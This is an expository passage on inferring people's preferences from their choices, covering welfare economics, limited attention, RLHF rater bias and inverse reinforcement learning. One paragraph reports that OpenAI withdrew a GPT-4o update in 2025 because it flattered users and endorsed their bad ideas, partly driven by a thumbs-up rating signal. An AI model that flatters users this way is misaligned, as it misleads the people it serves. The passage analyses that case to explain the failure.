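### Whether discarding lets the analyst impose values

Critics say that this freedom to drop choices lets analysts find whatever preferences they approve of. Bernheim shares some of that worry. Many economists who study self-control assume that a person's long-range plans express the real preference and that giving in to the moment is a bias. But one could as easily say that people overthink their plans and appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim wonders whether the usual assumption comes from successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like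 them.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who correct people's choices for error assume a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology has explained the shell's errors, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why it would value a mug at one particular price. They accept that some corrections are harmless. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has surely made a mistake, but there is no comparable outside standard for judging a choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

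An observer can, however, have grounds for dropping a choice that don't depend on what the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who chooses x after hearing the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, making the writing hard to read, the first choice is the better guide, and an observer can say so without having any opinion about x or y. In another of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus. The evidence that this was a mistake is that the visitor did not see the traffic.

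Bernheim later made the test more exact. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- It rests on an understanding of the options that conflicts with information the person had.
- Among the available options there is another that the person would choose over it when they understand the situation correctly.

An observer can often check the first condition directly by asking people factual questions about the options before they choose, or by tracking their eyes to see which lines of a list they read. Later regret is not enough, because relying on it simply favours what people think after choosing over what they thought before.

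This reply works well for informed preferences and much less well for reflective ones. Nobody in the snack experiment misread the menu, so the test gives no clear reason to drop either set of choices. An observer might ask the workers which of their two choices should count. But as Bernheim and Rangel observe, their answer would be another choice, made at another time of day, and treating it as final is a judgement that the choices alone can't justify. An observer who wants to infer reflective preferences has to make that judgement openly.

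The observer should settle the rule for dropping choices before seeing which options it will favour, and apply it to every choice made under the same condition. It also helps to publish the ranking with and without the doubtful choices, as Bernheim and Rangel recommend for cases where people disagree. Haste alone is a weak reason to drop a choice. In the laboratory it mostly made choices noisier, which justifies giving hurried choices less weight. Evidence that somebody never read the second option is a better reason to leave a choice out.

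### Preferences that people construct as they choose

The argument so far has assumed that there is a ranking to find. Many psychologists think people often put a preference together when they need one, and Bernheim finds this more convincing than the idea of a ranking stored in the head. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite at the same time, without any overall sense of how well life is going. When a choice or a question forces them to add these up, the weight they give to each may depend on what they happen to notice.

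*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the evidence for this view. The preferences people express depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The act of choosing can also change a preference. People tend to like an option better once they have picked it and to think less of the one they turned down, mainly if they had no strong or settled view beforehand.

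If that is right, some of the gaps in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking are permanent. When the worker chooses A in one condition and B in another, and understands both meals each time, there may be no further fact about which one the worker prefers. Repeated choices also become harder to interpret, because ordering A on Monday may be part of the reason the worker likes A on Tuesday.

This doesn't make all preferences arbitrary. The child who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will probably say so however the question is put. The evidence on choices that change later valuations suggests that the construction of preferences matters most when people start without a firm view, which is also when an observer would most like help from the data.

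Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences should not be the final target of AI design, even when designers can infer them. A ranking leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and some values may have no common scale. The standard theory of rational choice also provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

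Under such a standard, a lunch assistant would presumably have to be honest with a worker about what is in a meal, even if the worker would rather not know. But it would still need to find out whether the worker wants A or B, so the problem of inference remains. Preferences also affect the standards themselves, since each party negotiating them will argue for what it wants. The proposal is most persuasive as a limit on what a system may do with the preferences it infers.

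### What clicks show about the users of a product

Online companies infer preferences on a very large scale, mostly from engagement (clicks, replies and time spent). In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive self responds only to how tempting the next item is. If that item is tempting enough, the user keeps going, even if the reflective self would rather stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue or do something else. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the session may last longer than it wants.

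Suppose, for example, that the first item, news from a friend, is worth 3 to the reflective self, and each later item subtracts 1 because it wastes time. The reflective self would stop after the first item. If each next item has a 50 percent chance of tempting the impulsive self, the user sees 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 items on average, and the session is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If the platform raises the chance to 90 percent, the user sees 10 items on average, and the session is worth 3 − 9 = −6. Engagement is five times as high, but the user would have been better off not opening the app.

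A feed full of things the reflective self values could also keep someone scrolling for ten items. The time spent is the same in both cases, so a platform that measures only engagement can't tell them apart. In the model, this happens even when the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. Decisions users make away from the feed, such as setting a time limit or deleting the app, might be better evidence. But preferring that evidence means giving priority to the reflective self, and the model assumes that only the reflective self's welfare matters.

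In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. They also collected about ten tweets the person would have seen if Twitter had shown the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

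Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the newest-first timeline. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not the political tweets it chose. So engagement provided some information about what people wanted, but not about the kind of content that provokes them most.

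Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by the users' own answers. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what their own side was saying. Those answers serve as the better guide to preference in this comparison, but people's answers also contain errors.

Ratings can mislead too, even though users give them on purpose. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It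 did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

The warning signs before release also involved conflicting kinds of evidence. Users who tried the new model in trials seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users. A thumbs-up records momentary approval. Somebody who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may press the button because they believe it, and Bernheim's test would then give a reason to discard the rating. Somebody else may press it because they enjoy the warmth, without being misled by the praise. Both ratings look the same, so a company needs another source of evidence about what the user understood.

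### Tired and distressed raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI companies also pay raters to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The company trains a reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters are supposed to judge the quality of the answers, so any effect of their mood or tiredness on the judgements is unwanted.

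In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) provide a framework for checking whether this happens. They use "rater state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. They are particularly concerned that raters under prolonged strain might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

Suppose that raters in a normal state prefer answer y to its rival with probability p₀, and that a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose state shifts that probability by δ. The overall rate is then

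p = p₀ + f × δ

If raters would normally split evenly, 20 percent of labels come from strained raters, and strain adds 0.15 to those raters' rate, the overall rate rises from 0.50 to 0.53. As with shifts caused by hurry, collecting more labels will not remove the extra 0.03. The reward model uses the Boltzmann rule for two options, so this shift adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two scores.

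Training can enlarge the effect. Companies usually penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version, this training multiplies the odds of giving y rather than its rival by e^(0.12 ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

The judgments of raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also shift together. In one illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters' labels together carry about as much independent information as those of 48 unrelated raters. Agreement within a group would be poor evidence that the labels are sound.

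All these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Their main prediction is that a rater's liking for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Nobody outside the companies can currently test this, because the test needs each rater's work history. They propose an audit to check whether labels drift during a session or after a run of sensitive prompts. If the labels stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

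Better evidence that annotators' habits change over a long job comes from a different task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Over the same period, the average number of times a student gave the same label in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increase in two of the three students.

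Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the runs as a sign of labelling without much thought, but the change is fairly small. Given the final mix of labels in the dataset, tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6, so a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for part of the rise. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common, which is harder, though not impossible, to explain that way.

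Speed was a poor warning sign. The students worked faster as the job went on, but they spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. But agreement did vary with when they labelled a tweet. It was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The students may have applied similar standards when they worked at the same time, or they may have been sitting together and talking.

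A company that drops every fast label could therefore lose good data and keep bad data. It would do better to shuffle the items, so that long runs of one label are unlikely to come from the material itself, and to repeat some pairs later in each rater's session. If a rater's answers to the repeated pairs change late in the day, the company has reason to distrust all of that rater's late labels, including the ones it agrees with.

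## Establishing what options the person saw and what they believed

If an observer learns that the office worker who ordered meal A read only the first line of the menu, it may be better to correct the list of options than to drop the order from the record. A was the only option the worker saw, so the order is no evidence about whether the worker prefers A to B.

People may pass over an option because they could not have it, did not notice it or were wrong about it, so passing it over does not by itself show that they dislike it. A record of choices rarely shows which of these happened. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) points out that an option nobody chooses may be unavailable, unnoticed or very unappealing.

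### What unnoticed options do to revealed preference

*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) examines how far we can infer preferences from choices when people may overlook options. Perfectly consistent choices don't support any such inference, because a worker who orders A from every menu may prefer A or may have noticed only A.

Inconsistent choices can be more informative if we assume, as Masatlioglu and colleagues did in 2012, that removing an option a person had not noticed does not change what they notice. Suppose the worker orders A from a menu of A, B and C, but orders B when C is removed. If the worker had overlooked C, they would have noticed the same options without it and ordered A again. So the worker noticed C and preferred A to it.

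*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, variation in something like price lets an observer estimate both people's preferences and some features of their attention. Roughly, if an option becomes so cheap that almost anyone would want it, the people who still don't take it probably haven't noticed it. Without such variation, an observer can't tell how much people would gain from having the option pointed out to them.

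### Mistakes about the choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot learns someone's preferences but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

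The true choice set, C_H, contains the options the person was choosing among, so it excludes a pack they never noticed. The assumed choice set, C_R, contains the options the robot's model treats as available to them. The robot uses the Boltzmann choice rule to calculate the likelihood of the purchase under each possible preference, then updates its beliefs. The rule's denominator sums over the choice set, so an error in C_R produces wrong likelihoods.

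Suppose a shop has three packs, at €1, €2 and €3. The observer thinks it equally likely that the shopper prefers low prices (each extra euro lowers a pack's value by 1) or high prices (each extra euro raises it by 1). Beta is 1. In fact the shopper prefers low prices, but the €1 pack is on the bottom shelf and the shopper sees only the €2 and €3 packs. The shopper buys the €2 pack.

- A shopper who prefers low prices would choose €2 over €3 with probability e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + e⁻³), or 73 percent. One who prefers high prices would do so 27 percent of the time. An observer who knows what the shopper saw therefore puts the chance that they prefer low prices at 73 percent.
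- An observer who thinks the choice was between €1 and €2 sees somebody pay more than necessary. The two likelihoods swap, and the same purchase becomes 73 percent evidence of a taste for high prices.

Freedman and colleagues classify such mismatches with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person's true set contained the best option and B if only the robot's set did. The number is 1 if the robot's set is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if each set contains something the other lacks. The table applies these classes to the peanuts. Its last column comes from their simulations, in which regret is the reward lost because the robot had the wrong choice set.

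| Class | Packs seen | Packs assumed | Bought | Correct probability of preferring low prices | Observer's probability | Mean regret in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | €1, €2, €3 | €1, €2 | €1 | 88% | 73% | 0.04 |
| A2 | €1, €2 | €1, €2, €3 | €1 | 73% | 88% | −0.04 |
| A3 | €1, €2 | €1, €3 | €1 | 73% | 88% | −0.001 |
| B2 | €2, €3 | €1, €2, €3 | €2 | 73% | 50% | 0.228 |
| B3 | €2, €3 | €1, €2 | €2 | 73% | 27% | 2.059 |

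There is no class B1, because a subset of the true set can't contain an option the person lacked. If the person picks something outside the robot's set, the robot immediately detects that the set was wrong and can fall back on safe behaviour.

When the person could choose the best option, mistakes about the other options did little harm on average, though a single mistake can still hurt or help. The first two rows of the table mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret from such pairs is zero if each mismatch is as likely as its mirror image and the person would choose the same option from either set.

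The serious errors occur when the person lacked the best option and the robot's set also leaves out the worse options they rejected. Their choice may then be the worst option in the robot's set, leading the robot to conclude the opposite of the truth. In simulations where robots crossed grids containing lava to reach a goal worth 2, mean regret for this class was 2.059, about as bad as missing the goal. A few cases with very high regret account for most of that. Regret reached 24.7 in one of the 24 cases, while the median was zero in this class and every other.

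Freedman and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, a designer should assume a large choice set. In the peanut example, this leaves the observer undecided instead of leading them to the opposite of the correct conclusion. But it doesn't help if the shopper noticed only the €3 pack. An observer who assumes the shopper saw all three packs will put the chance that the shopper prefers low prices at 12 percent, when the purchase should have left it at 50 percent.

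One of the paper's experiments shows a similar problem. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot's regret was 0.666, even though it had assumed the larger set of options. So although assuming a large set is a sensible precaution, it is better to find out what the person saw.

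### Attention in a driving task

When drivers overlook something, it is usually an object on the road rather than a possible action. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who considers only some of the objects in view when planning. They call this simplified picture of the road a construal. The driver chooses the actions that would be best if the road contained only those objects, but carries them out on the real road.

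The model gives each construal a score:

score = expected reward on the real road when planning with the construal − number of objects in it + habit

The driver picks a construal with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose someone is overtaking a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Ignoring the car in the passing lane risks a crash, so including it is worth the effort. Including the parked car takes attention without changing the plan. The habit term covers learned tendencies to notice or ignore particular kinds of object. A driver from southern California, for example, may have learned to ignore ice.

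Banerjee and colleagues tested the model on a grid called DrivingWorld. A simulated car receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, and penalties of 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty itself, but a car on it has a 40 percent chance of sliding sideways. A driver with unlimited attention steers around both patches of ice on the road. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses the first patch and avoids the second, while one with a strong habit crosses both and may slide into the parked cars.

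They then fitted ordinary IRL to 100 trips on another road by a driver with the moderate habit. They gave the method the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random the driver's choices were and how much the driver cared about later rewards. The best fit was still poor. The original driver used two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The fitted driver used the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal.

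Ordinary IRL assumes that the driver has taken the ice into account, so it can explain the route only as a liking for ice or as carelessness. An assistance system built on that explanation might steer the car towards the ice instead of giving the driver the warning they needed.

A more flexible reward function would have fitted better. Rawat and Rust note that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability fits any behaviour perfectly. But such a reward, like a copied policy, may fail on a road where the ice is in a different place.

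Banerjee and colleagues used their model to infer the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers from their behaviour. It worked fairly well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars, because hitting one is so serious that drivers attend to them whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three habits concerning the direction and movement of other vehicles.

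These results show that the calculation is feasible, but not that it works on people. All the drivers were simulated, and each kept one construal for a whole trip. The method was also given the reward function in advance, so it has not yet separated inattention from preference when both are unknown.

### False beliefs and unusual preferences

A false belief and an unusual preference can lead to exactly the same choice. Suppose meal A is worth 1 to the office worker, and meal B is worth 3 if it contains no nuts but −10 if it does, because the worker is allergic. If q is the probability the worker gives to nuts, the expected value of B is

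3 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 3 − 13q

B is free of nuts, but the worker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it isn't. Its expected value is then 0.4, so the worker orders A. A colleague who knows that B is safe but doesn't much like it, and values it at 0.4, also orders A. Under the Boltzmann rule, the two would also make mistakes equally often.

The difficulty grows when actions have consequences over time. In a problem with ten states and two actions, behaviour consists of ten probabilities, one for taking the first action in each state. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns across the rewards, the beliefs about where each action leads and the weight on the future.

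Most economists deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An observer can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world. In the lunch example, the observer would assume the worker knew B was safe and conclude that the worker barely likes it. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded outcomes, without modelling beliefs, implicitly make the same assumption.

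Occasionally an observer already knows what a person wants and can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, Anderson and colleagues used the direction of serves to infer how servers thought each direction would affect their chances of winning. They attribute the servers' failure to play optimally to distorted beliefs. Few choices outside sport have such a clear goal.

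In the lunch example, the observer needs more data. The observer could ask the worker, before they order, how likely B is to contain nuts. An answer of 20 percent supports the explanation that the worker avoids B because of a false belief about nuts, and an answer of zero supports the explanation that they dislike B. The surveys of American workers about their employer's stock collected reported beliefs of this kind. Asking after the choice is riskier because people may report a belief that justifies what they did.

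Another possibility is to offer a choice in which the belief can't matter. If the kitchen puts a nut-free label on B and the worker trusts it, B is worth 3 to the worker, who will probably switch. The colleague will still usually choose A. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine the reward function up to a constant. But the proof requires the person to understand both environments, so the label helps only if people read it.

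A person's behaviour sometimes shows what they believed. Cognitive scientists model people as planners who may act on false beliefs, and infer both what they believe and what they want. Evans and colleagues do this for a diner who heads towards a closed noodle shop. Ignorance can also reflect preference. Hoiles and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust review, model people who gather information only while it seems worth the effort. A worker who never asks about the nuts may be badly informed because they don't care much about B.

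### When deprivation changes what people want

Someone who has gone without an option for years may no longer want it, and may turn it down when it becomes available. Correcting the choice set does not solve this problem, because the person's ranking of the options has changed too. Philosophers call such rankings adaptive preferences.

Jon Elster's model for adaptive preferences is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The preference changes without the person's awareness or control. Elster distinguishes this from learning, which tends to last. Someone who prefers the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country has adapted, whereas someone who has learned something will probably keep the new preference after moving back.

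Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never had much to want. His main evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows tended to have worse health and nutrition. Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing.

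In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Nussbaum objects that Elster's account is too broad. A short adult who gives up on professional basketball has also adjusted to what is possible, and is probably better off for it. She argues that adaptation is a problem when people stop wanting things they have a right to, so identifying the problem requires a theory of what those things are. One of her cases is Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma did not protest because she thought nothing would change.

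In another case involving a false belief, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not considered themselves malnourished and had not complained about their water. After a government education programme, they demanded clean water and a health visitor and did not want to return to their old way of life. Information probably helped change their demands, so this is weaker evidence of a changed preference than Jayamma's silence.

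An observer can also mistake a choice among bad options for a sign that the person's preferences have adapted to them. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a book in which the philosopher Serene Khader warns against this mistake. A woman who has unprotected sex despite a risk of HIV may be protecting her income and her physical safety from an angry husband. Her choice shows how she ranks the options she has, but not how she would rank better ones.

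It is uncertain how often people's preferences really adapt to their constraints. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But the chapter also quotes David Clark's judgement that the evidence in development studies gives only limited support to the idea that preferences adapt in this way.

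The main objection to correcting adaptive preferences is that it is paternalistic, because it means acting for people's own good in a way they would rather avoid. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises the concern that stricter tests of which desires count will encourage policies that override the desires people actually have. Nussbaum answers that governments should aim to give people the capability to do something and let them decide whether to do it. Khader answers that outsiders should work out any change with the people concerned, though she admits that some may still not want what would help them flourish.

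These replies are persuasive when the remedy is to add options, such as offering Jayamma equal pay. The offer forces nothing on her, and her response is better evidence of what she wants than any theory about her state of mind. The replies are less persuasive when somebody must choose for her. That person should report what she wants now separately from any estimate of what she would want in better circumstances, and should not treat the estimate as permission to overrule her.

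### What to record

Before inferring a preference, an observer should record the following.

**Options**

- The full list at the moment of choice, in the order the person met it, with prices and anything that had run out.
- Listed options that the person could not really take. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) notes that tight budgets and a lack of ready cash often remove options without the researcher knowing.
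- Every plausible version of the choice set, if the true one is uncertain, and whether the inferred ranking changes from one version to another.

**Attention**

- What the person looked at and for how long. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) lists eye-tracking and surveys among the methods researchers have used.
- Changes that draw attention to an option without making it any better, such as an advertisement or a new place on the menu, and whether choices changed with them.

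**Beliefs**

- What the person expected from each option, as a probability where possible, asked before the choice.
- What was actually true of each option at the time.
- At least one choice in which the doubtful belief could make no difference.

**History**

- How long any option has been out of reach, and whether the person has ever tried it.
- What the person chooses once they have had the option for long enough to get used to it, and whether they would go back.

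## Learning from imperfect demonstrations when errors are treated as noise

Slips can mislead even an observer who knows a person's options and what the person believed about them. People misread a price, press the wrong button or turn one street too early. The simplest way to handle such errors is to treat them as random, as the Boltzmann choice rule does for a single choice. Driving to work or playing a video game involves a long series of choices, which IRL researchers call a trajectory, so they needed a version of the rule for whole trajectories.

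### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled how drivers choose routes. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward for a route is a weighted sum of those features. The observer has to infer the weights from the routes drivers choose.

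An earlier method looked for behaviour with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator's, but many different mixtures of routes can share the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible while still matching the averages. The model then favours no route for reasons that the features don't capture. In this mixture,

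P(route) = e^(reward of the route) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same term over all the routes the driver could have taken. This is the Boltzmann rule with whole routes as the options. Fitting it takes five steps:

1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrated routes.
2. Pick some starting weights and calculate how often the model would take each route.
3. Calculate the model's own average feature counts.
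4. Raise the weight of any feature that the driver's routes contain more of than the model's, and lower the weight of any feature they contain less of.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the averages match. No other weights would then make the demonstrated routes more probable.

For example, a commuter who can take a flat route, a route with one hill or a route with two crosses 40 hills in 70 trips, an average of 0.57 per trip. With a weight of zero on hills, the model takes all three routes equally often and averages one hill per trip. This is more than the commuter's average, so fitting lowers the weight until it reaches −0.69, where each extra hill halves the probability of a route. The model then takes the flat route 57 percent of the time, the one-hill route 29 percent and the two-hill route 14 percent, which matches the commuter's average of 0.57 hills per trip.

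*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the fitted weights as Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraint. Each weight measures how strongly the model must favor or penalize a feature to reproduce its observed average, and it depends on the commuter's trips only through that average. Someone who took the flat route 50 times, the two-hill route 20 times, and the one-hill route never would get the same −0.69. But that person seems more likely to want exercise on certain days than to dislike hills and sometimes choose by mistake.

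If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a system that matches the person's average feature counts is guaranteed to earn the same average reward as the person, whatever the true weights are. But this also means the system can imitate the person well even if the fitted weights are wrong.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the model's most probable route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that always picks the fastest route. This is good evidence that the weights help predict where a driver will go, but weaker evidence about what drivers want, because a habit common to all 25 would improve the predictions as much as a preference would.

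The inference also depends on whether the randomness applies to whole routes or to each turn. In another example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes are equally good, and the first fork leads either to route 3 or to a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A driver who chooses at random among whole routes takes each one a third of the time, while one who chooses at random at each fork takes route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. So an observer who assumes randomness at each fork and sees a driver use all three routes equally will wrongly infer that the driver dislikes route 3.

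The formula suits a road map, where each turn leads to a known street. For actions with uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, does not need that assumption. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular form of IRL.

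### One beta for calm and hurried choices

For two options, the Boltzmann rule implies that

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = β × (value of A − value of B)

The left side is called the log-odds, which an observer can estimate from how often the person chooses each option. As with tea and coffee, the choices determine only the product on the right. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same limitation even though its formula contains no beta, because leaving beta out is equivalent to setting it to 1.

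Now suppose the office worker chooses meal A over meal B 80 percent of the time with twenty minutes to order, and 60 percent of the time with two minutes. The log-odds are ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. An observer who uses one beta for both conditions must attribute the whole drop to the worker's preference, and will conclude that it is less than a third as strong when the worker is hurried. But if hurrying only lowered beta from 1 to 0.29, the worker prefers A by the same amount in both conditions.

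This error does the most harm when an observer compares preferences that come from different conditions. Say the worker picks meals at leisure, taking A over B 80 percent of the time, and picks drinks in a rush, taking tea over coffee 60 percent of the time. With a single beta, the preference between meals will seem more than three times as strong as the preference between drinks. An assistant that can satisfy only one of them will give up the tea, which may be the wrong choice. The observer is also misled if half the orders for the same meals were hurried and nobody recorded which. The observer then sees A chosen 70 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.85, a figure that is wrong for both conditions.

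The remedy is to estimate a separate beta for each condition. The experiments on haste support this, since in several of them the main effect of time pressure was to make choices noisier. But if the observer lets both beta and the value differences change between conditions, the data can't determine either. Something has to anchor the scale, and there are several candidates:

- The observer can assume that preferences are the same in both conditions, set beta to 1 in the calm one and estimate it in the hurried one. Several pairs of meals make this assumption testable. If hurrying only cut beta to 0.29, a calm share of 70 percent should fall to 56, and a calm share of 90 percent should fall to 66. A pair that goes from 70 percent to 35 doesn't fit, because no positive beta can reverse which meal the worker usually chooses.
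- The observer can express every weight in a common unit. Ziebart and colleagues converted the costs of turns and roads into seconds of driving. Dividing one weight by another cancels beta. If a hill has a weight of −0.8 and a minute −0.4 at leisure, and the weights are −0.2 and −0.1 in a hurry, a hill is worth two minutes in both conditions. As with money in the gambles, the unit has to matter equally in both, which is doubtful for minutes when somebody is late.
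- In Bayesian methods, which start from a probability for each possible reward function, the starting probabilities can set the scale by stating how large rewards usually are.

Reliability also varies between people. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each demonstrator's reliability without labels for good and bad actions. It models every demonstrator as a mixture of the same good policy and the same poor one, in unknown proportions. The algorithm learns to predict which demonstrator took each action. Since the demonstrators differ only in their proportions, an action that is more typical of some demonstrators than others is evidence of one of the two policies.

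The data don't show which policy is the good one, so the algorithm can reverse the two. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to judge a few actions, and one judgment worked about as well as five. In tests with six simulated demonstrators, the estimates were almost exact when the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When the shares ranged only from 5 to 15 percent, between 21 and 57 percent of the actions the algorithm first labelled good were poor, though further training corrected most of these labels.

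### Guessing beta too high or too low

An observer who can't estimate beta has to assume a value. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that A is worth 1 more than B or that B is worth 1 more than A, and then sees the worker order B once. Assuming a beta of 1 raises the observer's probability that the worker prefers B from 50 to 73 percent, while assuming a beta of 5 raises it to more than 99 percent. But a worker who prefers A and has a true beta of 1 will order B on 27 percent of days, so the observer who assumed 5 may be almost certain of the wrong answer after a single lunch. If the true beta is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer only learns more slowly.

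Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of assuming the wrong beta, using simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. Their method produces a posterior over reward functions. The demonstrators had four values of beta, ranging from random to near-perfect behaviour, and the researchers ran the method on each demonstrator under each of the four assumed values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learned model and the demonstrator gave to the truly best action.

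With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a beta lower than the true value, and the assumed beta accounted for more of the variation in the results as demonstrations increased. Bajgar and colleagues concluded that it is better to underestimate beta slightly than to overestimate it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had already reported that overestimating beta is especially harmful, and that estimating it from data helps by avoiding overestimates.

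The demonstrators in the grid experiment followed the Boltzmann rule, so the result may not hold for people whose errors are biased in one direction. Assuming too low a beta also inflates the inferred value differences. Choices determine only the product of beta and those differences, so with plenty of data, halving the assumed beta doubles the inferred differences. The ranking of the options stays the same, but any comparison of the strength of these preferences with an amount of money, or with somebody else's preferences, will be wrong.

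### Learning to do better than the demonstrator

Maximum-entropy IRL reproduces the demonstrator's average performance, mistakes included. If a driver in a racing game crashes twice a lap, so will the model. In 2019, a team led by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published two methods for overcoming this limit.

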